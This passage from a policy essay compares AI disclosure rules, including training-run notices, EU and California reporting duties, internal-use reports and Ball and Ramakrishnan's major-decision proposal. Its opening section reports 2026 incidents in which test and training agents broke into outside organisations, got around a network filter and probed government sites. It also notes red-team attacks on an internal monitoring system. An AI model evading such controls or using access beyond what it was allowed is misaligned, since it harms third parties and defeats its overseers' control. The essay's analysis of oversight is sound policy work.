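The two main ways for a developer to disclose earlier are to notify officials that it plans or has begun a large training run, and to report regularly on how it uses its models internally.

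### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which models under test or in training reached computers they were not supposed to reach. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) covers the best-known one. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

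Anthropic's case became public on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models involved was internal to Anthropic.

OpenAI disclosed two more cases in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes an agent that got around a network filter during a training run and sent queries to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that other OpenAI agents probed US government websites over the summer.

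| What happened | When | When the public learned of it | Legal duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, later in July from OpenAI | No clear duty to tell the public; possibly a confidential report to the EU |
| Claude models under test broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | No clear duty to tell the public; possibly a confidential report to the EU |
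| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | None apparent |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | None apparent |

The last column involves some legal judgement. CNA, a news outlet, explained in September that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws can apply, depending on the consequences. Whether or not a model escaped its developer's control, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks.

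SB 53 does cover control, but its incident categories are narrow. The category closest to these cases is deception by a model. Deception counts even if it injures no one, but only if the model uses it against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July attack met all of these conditions. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

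The EU's Code of Practice may fit these cases better. Kodama and Chen list a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the European AI Office, and Charnock and colleagues read the Code as covering incidents across a model's whole lifecycle. That could include a break-in by a model still being tested, though again the report would go to the regulator, not the public.

A duty to report also can't cover incidents that a developer hasn't noticed. At least three months passed between the first Claude breach and Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI identified its role in the Hugging Face attack after the victim had already gone public. Officials who want early warning therefore need to know how well a company monitors its models, as well as what has gone wrong.

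OpenAI responded to the incidents by pausing some of its training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it promised to resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

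No law appears to have required OpenAI to pause or to disclose the pauses. But the pauses suggest that early notice is practical, because a company that can delay its largest planned run for weeks must know which run that is and roughly when it will start. OpenAI also told the public that the run existed, which is more than most proposals for training notices would require.

### The American plan for training-run notices

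The United States came close to a permanent system of training notices. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The government relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence.

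The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed turning the survey into a regular duty. The Federal Register (2024) sets out how this would have worked:

1. A company checks whether it is carrying out, or plans within six months to carry out, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also checks whether it is acquiring a computing cluster above a certain size.
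2. If so, it emails the Bureau on the next of four fixed dates, which are 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The notice lists everything the company plans for the following six months.
3. The Bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer. The questions must cover its training activities, who holds the weights and how it protects them, the results of tests in which experts attack the model to find flaws, and other matters of safety or national security.
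4. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If the Bureau only wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
5. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop until it has something to report.

The cluster rule would have given the earliest warning, because the Bureau would have known about a company's computing capacity before the company had decided what to train on it. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast connections between machines. At that peak, 10²⁶ operations take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Actual training is well below peak speed, but a company with such a cluster could still complete a reportable run within weeks.

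How early the Bureau heard about the run itself would have depended on when the developer settled its plan. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, plans to start its pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (decision 1) on 1 March. If it settles the plan by 15 January, the notice it sends that day must include the run. The Bureau might send questions on 25 January, and Larkfield would have to answer by 24 February, five days before training begins. If Larkfield settles the plan on 20 January instead, the run first appears in the notice of 15 April, more than six weeks after it started. A rule requiring notice a fixed number of days before each run would prevent this delay, but companies would lose the convenience of four known notice dates a year.

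The Commerce proposal would probably not have covered Larkfield's reinforcement-learning run on an old base model (decision 2). The run produces a frontier model under California's law, which adds together the compute from a model's training stages. The Commerce trigger referred to a single run, and on the plainest reading, this run's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not have required a notice to the Bureau.

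The burden was small for companies of this size. The Bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The Bureau wanted the notices to show whether the defence industry would have access to advanced models, whether those models were reliable and secure enough to use, and whether an adversary could misuse them. It did not present the notices mainly as a restraint on developers, and said the information could even show a need to stimulate development. A government can want early notice of a training run without wanting to stop it, and the proposal gave the Bureau no power to do so.

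The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, as The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records, and no final rule appears to have followed. Companies answered the January 2024 survey, but the Bureau treated the answers as confidential, so there is little public evidence about whether officials found them useful.

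### Notification under Europe's AI Act

Article 52 of the EU AI Act, now in force, requires a provider to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must do so without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

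For a large run, this deadline comes early. Suppose Larkfield's run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days at a steady pace. The run would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on the third day, so Larkfield's notice would be due by day 17 even if Larkfield hadn't expected to cross it. In practice, Larkfield would know from its plans that it would, so the two weeks could begin before training did.

The European duty has no fixed reporting dates, so it avoids the delay that the American calendar could cause. But it is narrower in an important way, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by Kodama and Chen, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe clearly has to notify, but one that plans to keep a model for its own research could argue that the definition excludes it,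 even though that model might be more worrying.

### California's confidential reports on internal use

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a large frontier developer that assesses the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its findings every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing.

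The duty is to summarise assessments, so its value depends on whether the company makes them and how good they are. Other parts of the Act help somewhat by requiring a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those assessments before deploying a model or using one extensively internally. Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty for breaking the framework at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

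The definition of catastrophic risk limits the summaries further. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. A developer whose models had doubled the pace of its research might not mention this in a summary, because faster research isn't a catastrophic risk under the Act.

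Very few people will read these summaries. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. The Act lets the Office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but the statute requires it to cover only incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. Californians may therefore never learn how thorough the summaries are.

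New York's RAISE Act will also require confidential quarterly summaries. The EU's Code is more concrete and calls for a description of how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose.

### What an internal-use report could contain

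Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with a list of questions in four categories. The list applies to any model that performs privileged tasks, even if the public can also use it. Earlier definitions covered only models that a company kept to itself, so a developer could have ended its reporting duty by releasing the model while its agents kept doing the same internal work.

| Category | What the developer would report | Main risk of reporting it |
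|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones, their scores on a few benchmarks for automating AI research, their share of internal inference, and any areas in which they are much stronger | Rivals learn about new training runs and how the company divides its computing power |
| Usage | What tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Rivals learn about workflows, and heavy reliance on AI may attract criticism |
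| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors and controls the models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn where the safeguards are weak |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, who has access, what behaviour it watches for, how it would respond, and how it updates its rules | The company may avoid examining itself closely, or may excuse its practices by pointing to a weaker rival |

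Knowing that an internal model is a fine-tuned version of a public one lets outsiders infer something about its safety training. The share of inference devoted to internal use matters because a company can make a model more effective by giving it more computing power, and because a shift toward internal use may mean that the company is automating its research. The number of hours a model works unsupervised indicates how much damage an accident could do before anyone noticed.

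Larkfield's decision 3, to let an unreleased model work as an agent inside the company, shows how much the questions would add. Under SB 53, Larkfield would summarise any catastrophic risk assessment it had made. Under this proposal, it might also have to report that the agent works for eight hours at a time without human steering, and that human experts review 60 percent of the changes it makes to the code that trains the next model. An official could compare those figures with the previous quarter's or with another company's.

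The authors recognise that answering everything would be burdensome, so they prioritise four items: the behaviour a company monitors and its planned responses, how internal models differ from public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of training-pipeline changes that a human reviews. The last could mislead if a tired engineer approved hundreds of changes a day, so the authors would also have companies describe how they review changes. They suggest that a later version could count the defects that reviewers find.

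A company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The 90-day deadline is easy to enforce, while the other trigger catches important changes between deadlines. The paper proposing this leaves the definition of "significant change" for later work, but it describes a proposal by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would update its report when something invalidated its last published safety case, and the length of the new report would depend on how much the capability or risk had grown. If little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm the old report. Charnock and colleagues would add a report for each new privileged use, even if the company thought the existing safety case covered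 it.

The main weakness of disclosure before release is that it is hard to verify. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually can't test an internal one, so a company could understate what its model does or how often its safeguards fail. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because the company's published framework creates a written record that regulators can later use against it. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The written record and the prohibition should deter most outright lies, but they do less to prevent optimistic testing or vague answers.

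Outside access would help more, and some developers have already allowed it. In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal deployment. The companies gave this access voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require it.

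Some groups want a federal disclosure duty. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had earlier criticised SB 53 as a federal standard. The framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, a subject that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk largely leaves out. This would give the federal government a closer look at the practice while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes its relationship with developers. According to CNA, members of Congress have also introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Officials would learn of failures under that bill, whereas the framework covers ordinary research use even when nothing has gone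 wrong.

### Changing plans, failed experiments and rivals

A developer may object that it can't accurately report plans that keep changing because chips arrive late, a promising method fails in a small trial, or a rival's launch changes the company's priorities. The Commerce proposal dealt with this through quarterly forecasts, so a company could drop a cancelled run from its next notice. A law could also protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

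A harder problem is deciding when an idea becomes a plan. A company that wanted to delay its notice could keep calling a run tentative until the week it began. Very large runs require reserving tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and a regulator could treat that reservation as the plan. This wouldn't work as well for smaller runs on computers that a company already owns and uses for many purposes.

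A high compute threshold largely addresses another objection developers might raise, that most experiments lead nowhere and officials would receive many reports about work that never mattered. The Bureau observed in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, and no company uses that much compute on a casual experiment. But the same threshold excludes successful experiments that use less compute. The reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 and the distillation behind o3-mini brought large gains, and a developer could now use either method in a run too small to require a notice. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs but also produce many more reports about work that never mattered.

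Internal-use reports work better than training notices for failed experiments. A company will not give important work to an experimental model that turns out to be useless, so it will have little to report about it. A model that staff rely on has proved useful, even if it took little compute to train. Internal-use reports come later than training notices, but they cover models already at work in the company. They are also more relevant to the incidents of 2026. If OpenAI had notified officials in January that it planned a large run, they would have learned nothing from the notice about the test environment that failed in July. A report on its agents' access and monitoring might have led someone to ask about that environment.

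Requiring a report whenever internal use changes significantly has the opposite weakness to a threshold, since it could demand too many reports. Charnock and colleagues admit that such changes may be frequent, and that a company under pressure might rush its reports or prepare them poorly. If developers had to report every new task they gave an agent, their staff would soon treat reporting as a formality.

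Commercial secrecy is the most serious of the three concerns. Rivals who hear about a large run learn how much a company is spending and roughly when its next model might appear, and details of the training method could be worth far more to them. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers tell only the government about current and upcoming training runs, including their architecture, compute, data and training objectives. Developers would share information about risks and safeguards more widely, with independent experts and with other developers that contributed reports of their own.

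The Commerce proposal followed a similar principle, since the Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing what companies submit unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Charnock and colleagues would also let companies publish rough summaries, rather than details, of how they divide their computing power.

Keeping disclosures confidential addresses most of the concern about rivals, but an agency that held the training plans of every leading developer would attract foreign intelligence services, and one leak could expose all the plans. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, ahead of technical competence, the authority to act and independence.

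Disclosure could also make companies compete harder. If a developer learned that a rival had moved much of its computing power to automated research, it might do the same. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend that figures likely to have this effect go only to regulators or to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. That would keep the figures from rivals, but the public would have to rely on a small number of officials to understand the reports and act on them.

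## The case for disclosing major decisions, whatever they are called

A disclosure duty that begins at release doesn't cover what happens earlier, and one that begins with a large training run doesn't cover gains a company makes in other ways. Lawmakers could keep adding events that trigger disclosure, but Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a law that doesn't depend on a list of events. Under their proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, the law would apply to a company because of how much it spends on AI. The company would report at regular intervals on what its models can do and, between reports, disclose any major decision, whatever the company called it. Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper. Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar who has written about liability for harm from AI.

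### Covering the company instead of the model

The paper's sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts only work on advanced models, trained on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The clause would not cover a bank that spent $2 billion on fraud-detection software, but it would cover a new company planning to spend $1.5 billion on a general-purpose model in its first year, even before the company had trained anything.

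Ball and Ramakrishnan favor a spending threshold for practical reasons. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often, and legislators without technical training can follow a budget more easily than a shift in training methods. They also argue that a high threshold exempts startups and lets an agency with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American firms that, by the paper's count, build frontier systems.

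Their more important reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might vet new staff carelessly, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to catch such mistakes. No model has changed in any of these cases. Dangers can also come from combinations of models. A company could run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with too little compute to count under a model-based law. Or it could own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Tests of either model alone could miss what the two can do together.

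Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of the main alternative, regulating how people use AI. The Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users can also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

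A month earlier, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) had taken the opposite view of company-level thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warning that they may cover large firms that are only exploring AI. This is a good objection to thresholds based on revenue or staff numbers, but a weaker one to the Carnegie clause, which counts only money spent on developing general-purpose models.

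A dollar figure can still go out of date. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on an earlier version of the California report, says that "discrete, quantitative thresholds are particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". If training gets cheaper, $1 billion will buy far more capability than it does now, and the threshold will miss companies its drafters would have wanted to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to adjust the figure, but claim that this will happen less often than with a compute threshold, which seems likely.

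They also allow for a mixed approach, in which a law applies to any developer that has trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or with $100 million of computing power, but imposes duties on the whole company. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back some of the problems of defining a model. California's SB 53 is already close to this approach, since its compute threshold triggers some duties that govern the company's conduct, such as publishing a safety framework.

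### A regular report and a duty to disclose major decisions

In a single paragraph of their paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals whether it has discovered major new capabilities or dangerous new propensities in any model or system that it is "training, storing, or deploying". A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users, rather than something it can do. The company would also describe the tests it ran to find out and the precautions it took. The report would cover stored models, including any that the company had finished training but never used.

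Between these reports, the company would disclose any major decision "likely to involve a substantial capability gain or pose a substantial marginal risk" of certain severe harms. This would apply whether the company described the decision as releasing a new model, changing an old one, integrating one into a new system, or trying a new form of training or algorithmic design.

This wording is meant to avoid defining what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any definition would fail. A strict one would demand a full disclosure each time a developer adjusted a model's weights or the software around it. A looser one would have to name the technical features that matter, and nobody knows well enough which features create serious risks. If the duty depends on a decision's likely effects, they argue, the law doesn't need to determine where one model ends and another begins.

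A parallel case is the model specification, or model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, for instance when a user's instructions conflict with the developer's. A law that required a spec for each new model would have to define which models are new. The law could instead require a current, published spec to cover every model the company offers to the public. The company could write one spec for all its models, as some developers already do, or several for models that it wants to behave differently. A regulator would pick any public model and check whether a spec covers it.

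The parallel is helpful, but it supports the regular report better than it supports the duty to disclose major decisions. A company must keep its models covered by a spec at all times, so nobody has to judge how much a model has changed before asking whether a spec covers it. A regular report on capabilities is similar because it describes what the company has on the reporting date. The duty to disclose major decisions depends on the size of a change, and the spec example does not show how to measure that.

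Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "many substantive difficulties will remain", including how to detect and describe new capabilities and how to measure the risks. They think these problems are inherent in the subject, whereas disputes about what counts as a new model result from a poor choice of legal category.

They also present the two duties as an illustration of what a developer "might be required" to do. They don't endorse any particular set of duties, partly because the two of them may disagree about the details, but they say that meaningful transparency requirements of some kind seem warranted. The paper doesn't settle how often a company would report, whether it would disclose a decision before or after acting on it, or whether the reports would go to the public, the government or someone else. A legislator who wanted to use the idea would have to decide these points.

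The invented developer Larkfield illustrates how far the duty to disclose might extend. The answers below are judgements about a rule that nobody has yet written in detail.

| No. | Larkfield's decision | Would it have to disclose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a large pretraining run | Yes | The purpose of the run is a large capability gain |
| 2 | Starts a large reinforcement-learning run on an old base | Probably | Such runs have brought large gains before |
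| 3 | Lets an unreleased model work as an agent inside the company | Probably | Access to code and infrastructure adds risk, even with the same weights |
| 4 | Releases a new flagship | Yes, unless it only repackages an older one | Many more people can use or misuse a stronger model |
| 5 | Swaps in a newer checkpoint | Depends on the checkpoint | It may fix a small fault or bring a large gain |
| 6 | Releases a small distilled model | Possibly | It doesn't surpass its teacher, but it spreads the ability more cheaply |
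| 7 | Connects a model to a new harness | Depends on the harness | It may add a lot or nothing |
| 8 | Raises the inference budget tenfold | Probably | More computing time improves results on many tasks |
| 9 | Relaxes a cyber safeguard for chosen customers | Possibly | Capability stays the same, and the added risk depends on vetting |
| 10 | Changes the tone of the system prompt | No | Neither capability nor risk changes much |

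SB 53 clearly requires a release report only for the new flagship. The major-decision duty would also cover both training runs, the internal agent and probably the larger inference budget. It would not rely on the compute figures that determine whether SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. Whether it covered the other decisions would depend on how much each change matters.

### Whether "substantial" only moves the problem

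A sceptic could say that Ball and Ramakrishnan have replaced one undefined phrase, "substantially modified", with two others, "substantial capability gain" and "substantial marginal risk". This is partly true, because two engineers at Larkfield could disagree about whether a new harness brings a substantial gain just as easily as about whether it substantially modifies the model.

Under SB 53, a developer has to decide whether it is deploying a new model and, if not, whether it has substantially modified an old one. Under a duty to disclose major decisions, it would only have to decide how large the change is, measured by the gain in capability or the increase in the risk of severe harm. A company couldn't call a change minor because it involved little retraining. Arguments about whether a change matters would at least concern something outsiders care about.

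The proposal could reduce disclosure about some new models. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model even if it considers the model hardly better than the last one. If the only duty were to disclose major decisions, the developer could argue that the gain was not substantial and publish nothing until its next regular report. A legislator could avoid this by keeping the release report and adding the duty to disclose major decisions, and nothing in the Carnegie paper rules that out.

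Decisions, like models, have unclear boundaries. Suppose a regulator treats a 10-point gain on a cyber benchmark as substantial, and Larkfield replaces its checkpoint every week for ten weeks, gaining 1.5 points each time. Each replacement falls well below the threshold, but the total gain is 15 points. Larkfield could describe this as ten small decisions, while a regulator could describe it as one large decision to keep improving the model. The regular report handles this case better than any definition of a decision could, provided that Larkfield has to compare its models with those in its previous report rather than with last week's checkpoint.

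A single gain can also involve several decisions. Larkfield might start a training run in March, let its staff use the model in July and release it in October. Each step could add substantial risk by giving the model more access or more users. Requiring a full disclosure every time would be wasteful, and a short update to the first would probably be enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend their proposal by attributing its remaining problems to "the difficulty of the underlying terrain". That is fair, but laws often use a crude test because the subject is difficult and the test is easy to apply. Their own $1 billion threshold is such a test, since it doesn't measure danger. The proposal uses this simple proxy to decide which companies the law covers, but requires a hard judgement about what those companies must disclose between reports. I think this is a reasonable division, because a handful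 of very large companies have the resources to make hard judgements and thousands of small ones don't. But it makes the disclosure duty vague, and that is the part of the law a company could break.

Few people seem to have replied to the Carnegie paper in print, but an objection to one of Ball's posts from 2026 could also apply to it. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that the policy debate treats AI as a single object when it is a system of layers, and that once people merge the layers, "any risk can justify sweeping oversight". The major-decision duty does merge them, since it would apply the same phrase to training, software, safeguards and release. This would be a serious fault in a law that required permission for each decision. A duty to disclose restrains a company much less, so its breadth is easier to accept.

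### Whether the duty rewards a developer for not looking

Since compute is a poor proxy for danger, a legislator might prefer a law that applies to a developer once its model shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's best arguments against model-based laws is that this would give developers a reason not to investigate their models, because whatever they found could bring them under the law. That would do considerable damage because the public relies heavily on developers' own research to learn what these models can do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to continue even if independent testing expands. Dangerous properties would also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

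A spending threshold removes this incentive for coverage, because the law covers any company that spends $1 billion, whatever its tests show. But the duty to disclose major decisions brings some of the incentive back. A company has to disclose a decision that is *likely* to involve a substantial gain, and a company that hasn't tested a new checkpoint can say it had no reason to expect a gain.

Suppose Larkfield's new checkpoint would score 12 points higher than the old one on a cyber benchmark. If Larkfield runs the benchmark before the swap, it has to disclose the swap. If it checks only that the formatting fault is gone, it can make the swap without disclosing it, and may not know that the new checkpoint scores higher.

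The incentive to stay ignorant is weaker here than in the case the paper criticises, where one bad result would subject a company to an entire body of regulation. Larkfield already makes disclosures and would only have to make one more. Developers also have commercial reasons to learn what their models can do. Still, a disclosure could bring bad publicity or give a future plaintiff evidence, so some companies under pressure to launch might prefer not to know.

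Much would depend on how the drafters defined "likely". If the word referred to what the company actually believed, ignorance would be a good defence. If it referred to what a competent developer would have expected, skipping an obvious test would not excuse Larkfield. An objective standard works best where competent developers can forecast gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that scaling laws allow rough forecasts for large pretraining runs. A developer that starts one can therefore hardly claim to be surprised by a gain. That claim is more believable when the gain comes from reinforcement learning or a new harness.

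The regular report partly fixes this problem. Its first half has the same weakness as the duty it supports, because a company reports the capabilities it has "discovered" and can't discover what it never looks for. But the company must also describe its tests. If Larkfield hasn't run a cyber test since January, it will either say so in its next report or leave a conspicuous gap, and an official can ask why. A failure to look therefore becomes visible within a few months, but Larkfield still doesn't have to test, or to test well. To fix that, a law would need to set a minimum standard of testing, such as requiring a company to repeat its main tests for severe risks before each report.

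### Split companies and developers below the threshold

A company might try to escape a spending threshold by splitting up. If Larkfield spends $1.5 billion a year, it could split into three companies that each spend $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, bankruptcy law can pool the assets of related companies, labour law can treat several businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a firm. Very few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a bad-faith attempt to be especially obvious.

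This reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for the question of which costs count. Suppose Larkfield builds a $2 billion computing cluster and uses 45 percent of it for research and 55 percent for serving customers. A drafter has to decide whether to count $900 million, the full $2 billion, or nothing as research spending. A startup might also receive free computing time from a cloud company that owns a small share of it, so its accounts might show little spending. These questions resemble the ones Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about counting compute, but they matter less in practice, because a leading developer will exceed $1 billion on any reasonable count, and accountants and auditors already know how to examine a company's spending.

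Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that a dangerous developer may spend too little to be covered. Capabilities that now require a frontier developer might become cheap, and models well behind the frontier could then help many people make biological weapons. They concede that entity-based regulation might not be adequate then, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would continue to create their own risks, such as new forms of deception during training, which someone would have to study.

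They consider several remedies for developers behind the frontier and are happy with none. If only a few firms had the dangerous capability, separate rules could cover them, but the capability would probably spread further. Strict limits on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They cautiously allow that a law could cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, though this would revive the incentive not to look for those capabilities. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the general problem.

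A disclosure law could still provide some indirect warning about small developers, because many of them build on models that larger companies have published. If Larkfield decided to publish a flagship model's weights, that would be a major decision under almost any reading, and the company could describe in its disclosure what others might do with the model. This kind of disclosure would give no warning about a small company that found a cheaper method by itself.

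### Ball's draft statute of 2025

After leaving government, Ball wrote a complete federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It keeps the spending threshold but drops most of the disclosure scheme that he and Ramakrishnan had sketched.

The threshold is $1 billion in costs over the previous 36 months. The company recalculates this total on a rolling basis and includes its affiliates' costs. An affiliate is any entity under common control, and owning 25 percent of the voting interests is enough for control, so Larkfield's three subsidiaries would count as one company. The draft is less clear about the computing cluster. It counts costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so Larkfield could argue that a cluster it uses mostly for customers doesn't count.

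The draft's threshold is lower than the Carnegie one because it counts spending over three years. A company that spent $400 million a year would reach $1.2 billion in three years and come under the draft, but it would never come under the Carnegie clause. However, a fast-growing newcomer has more time under the draft. The Carnegie clause applies as soon as a company plans to spend $1 billion in a year. Under the draft, a company must publish its first safety framework 120 days after its audited accounts show that it has reached the threshold.

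Each covered company would have to publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It would also have to state how it determines that "a model or system is substantially modified". After such a modification, the company would run new tests, reconsider its safeguards and update its published documents before or when it deploys the result. The Federal Trade Commission could write rules that further define substantial modification and specify when a company needs new tests.

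| | Carnegie illustration | Ball's draft statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that spend, or plan to spend, over $1 billion in a year | Companies that have spent at least $1 billion in 36 months, with affiliates |
| Regular report on new capabilities | Yes | No |
| What calls for disclosure in between | Any major decision | A substantial modification, before or at deployment |
| Who says what is substantial | Left open | The developer, subject to any rules from the Federal Trade Commission |

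The draft keeps more of the Carnegie idea than this table suggests. Its test applies to systems as well as models, and its definition of a system includes the tools, code and settings around the weights. Larkfield's new harness could therefore count as a substantial modification even though the weights stay the same. The framework also has to include matters that no model-based rule would cover, such as who may authorise a training run, how the company separates its testers from its product teams, and how it handles risks from internal use.

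The draft also keeps part of the capability report. It counts the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold as a critical safety incident, alongside stolen weights and loss of control. The company must specify in its framework whom it will notify of such incidents and how quickly. But the company sets the threshold and writes most of the reporting commitment. A developer that set its thresholds high or tested rarely would have fewer incidents to report, so the draft also creates an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities.

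The most important thing the draft loses is the phrase about major decisions. It goes back to "substantially modified", so someone again has to decide whether a particular model or system has changed enough. The draft requires Larkfield to describe how it authorises training runs, but not to disclose that it has started one. Federal Trade Commission rules could make the test for modifications much more precise, but the draft allows the Commission to write them without requiring it to.

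Even the model spec requirement is less simple in the draft than in the Carnegie version, which would require an up-to-date spec for every public model. The draft requires one from developers of language models made for children, and from developers that have at least 25 million monthly users and products minors might use. They must update it once a year and before "material changes in features or intended use", so here too someone has to decide which changes are material.

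Ball explained some of these choices in *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He said that the framework requirement builds on the California law that many large companies had come to support, which probably explains why the draft reuses California's wording. He also presented transparency as a modest demand on companies in exchange for a three-year period in which states could not impose several kinds of AI law on developers, including new disclosure mandates. If Congress had passed the draft, a state that wanted to add a major-decision duty would have had to wait.

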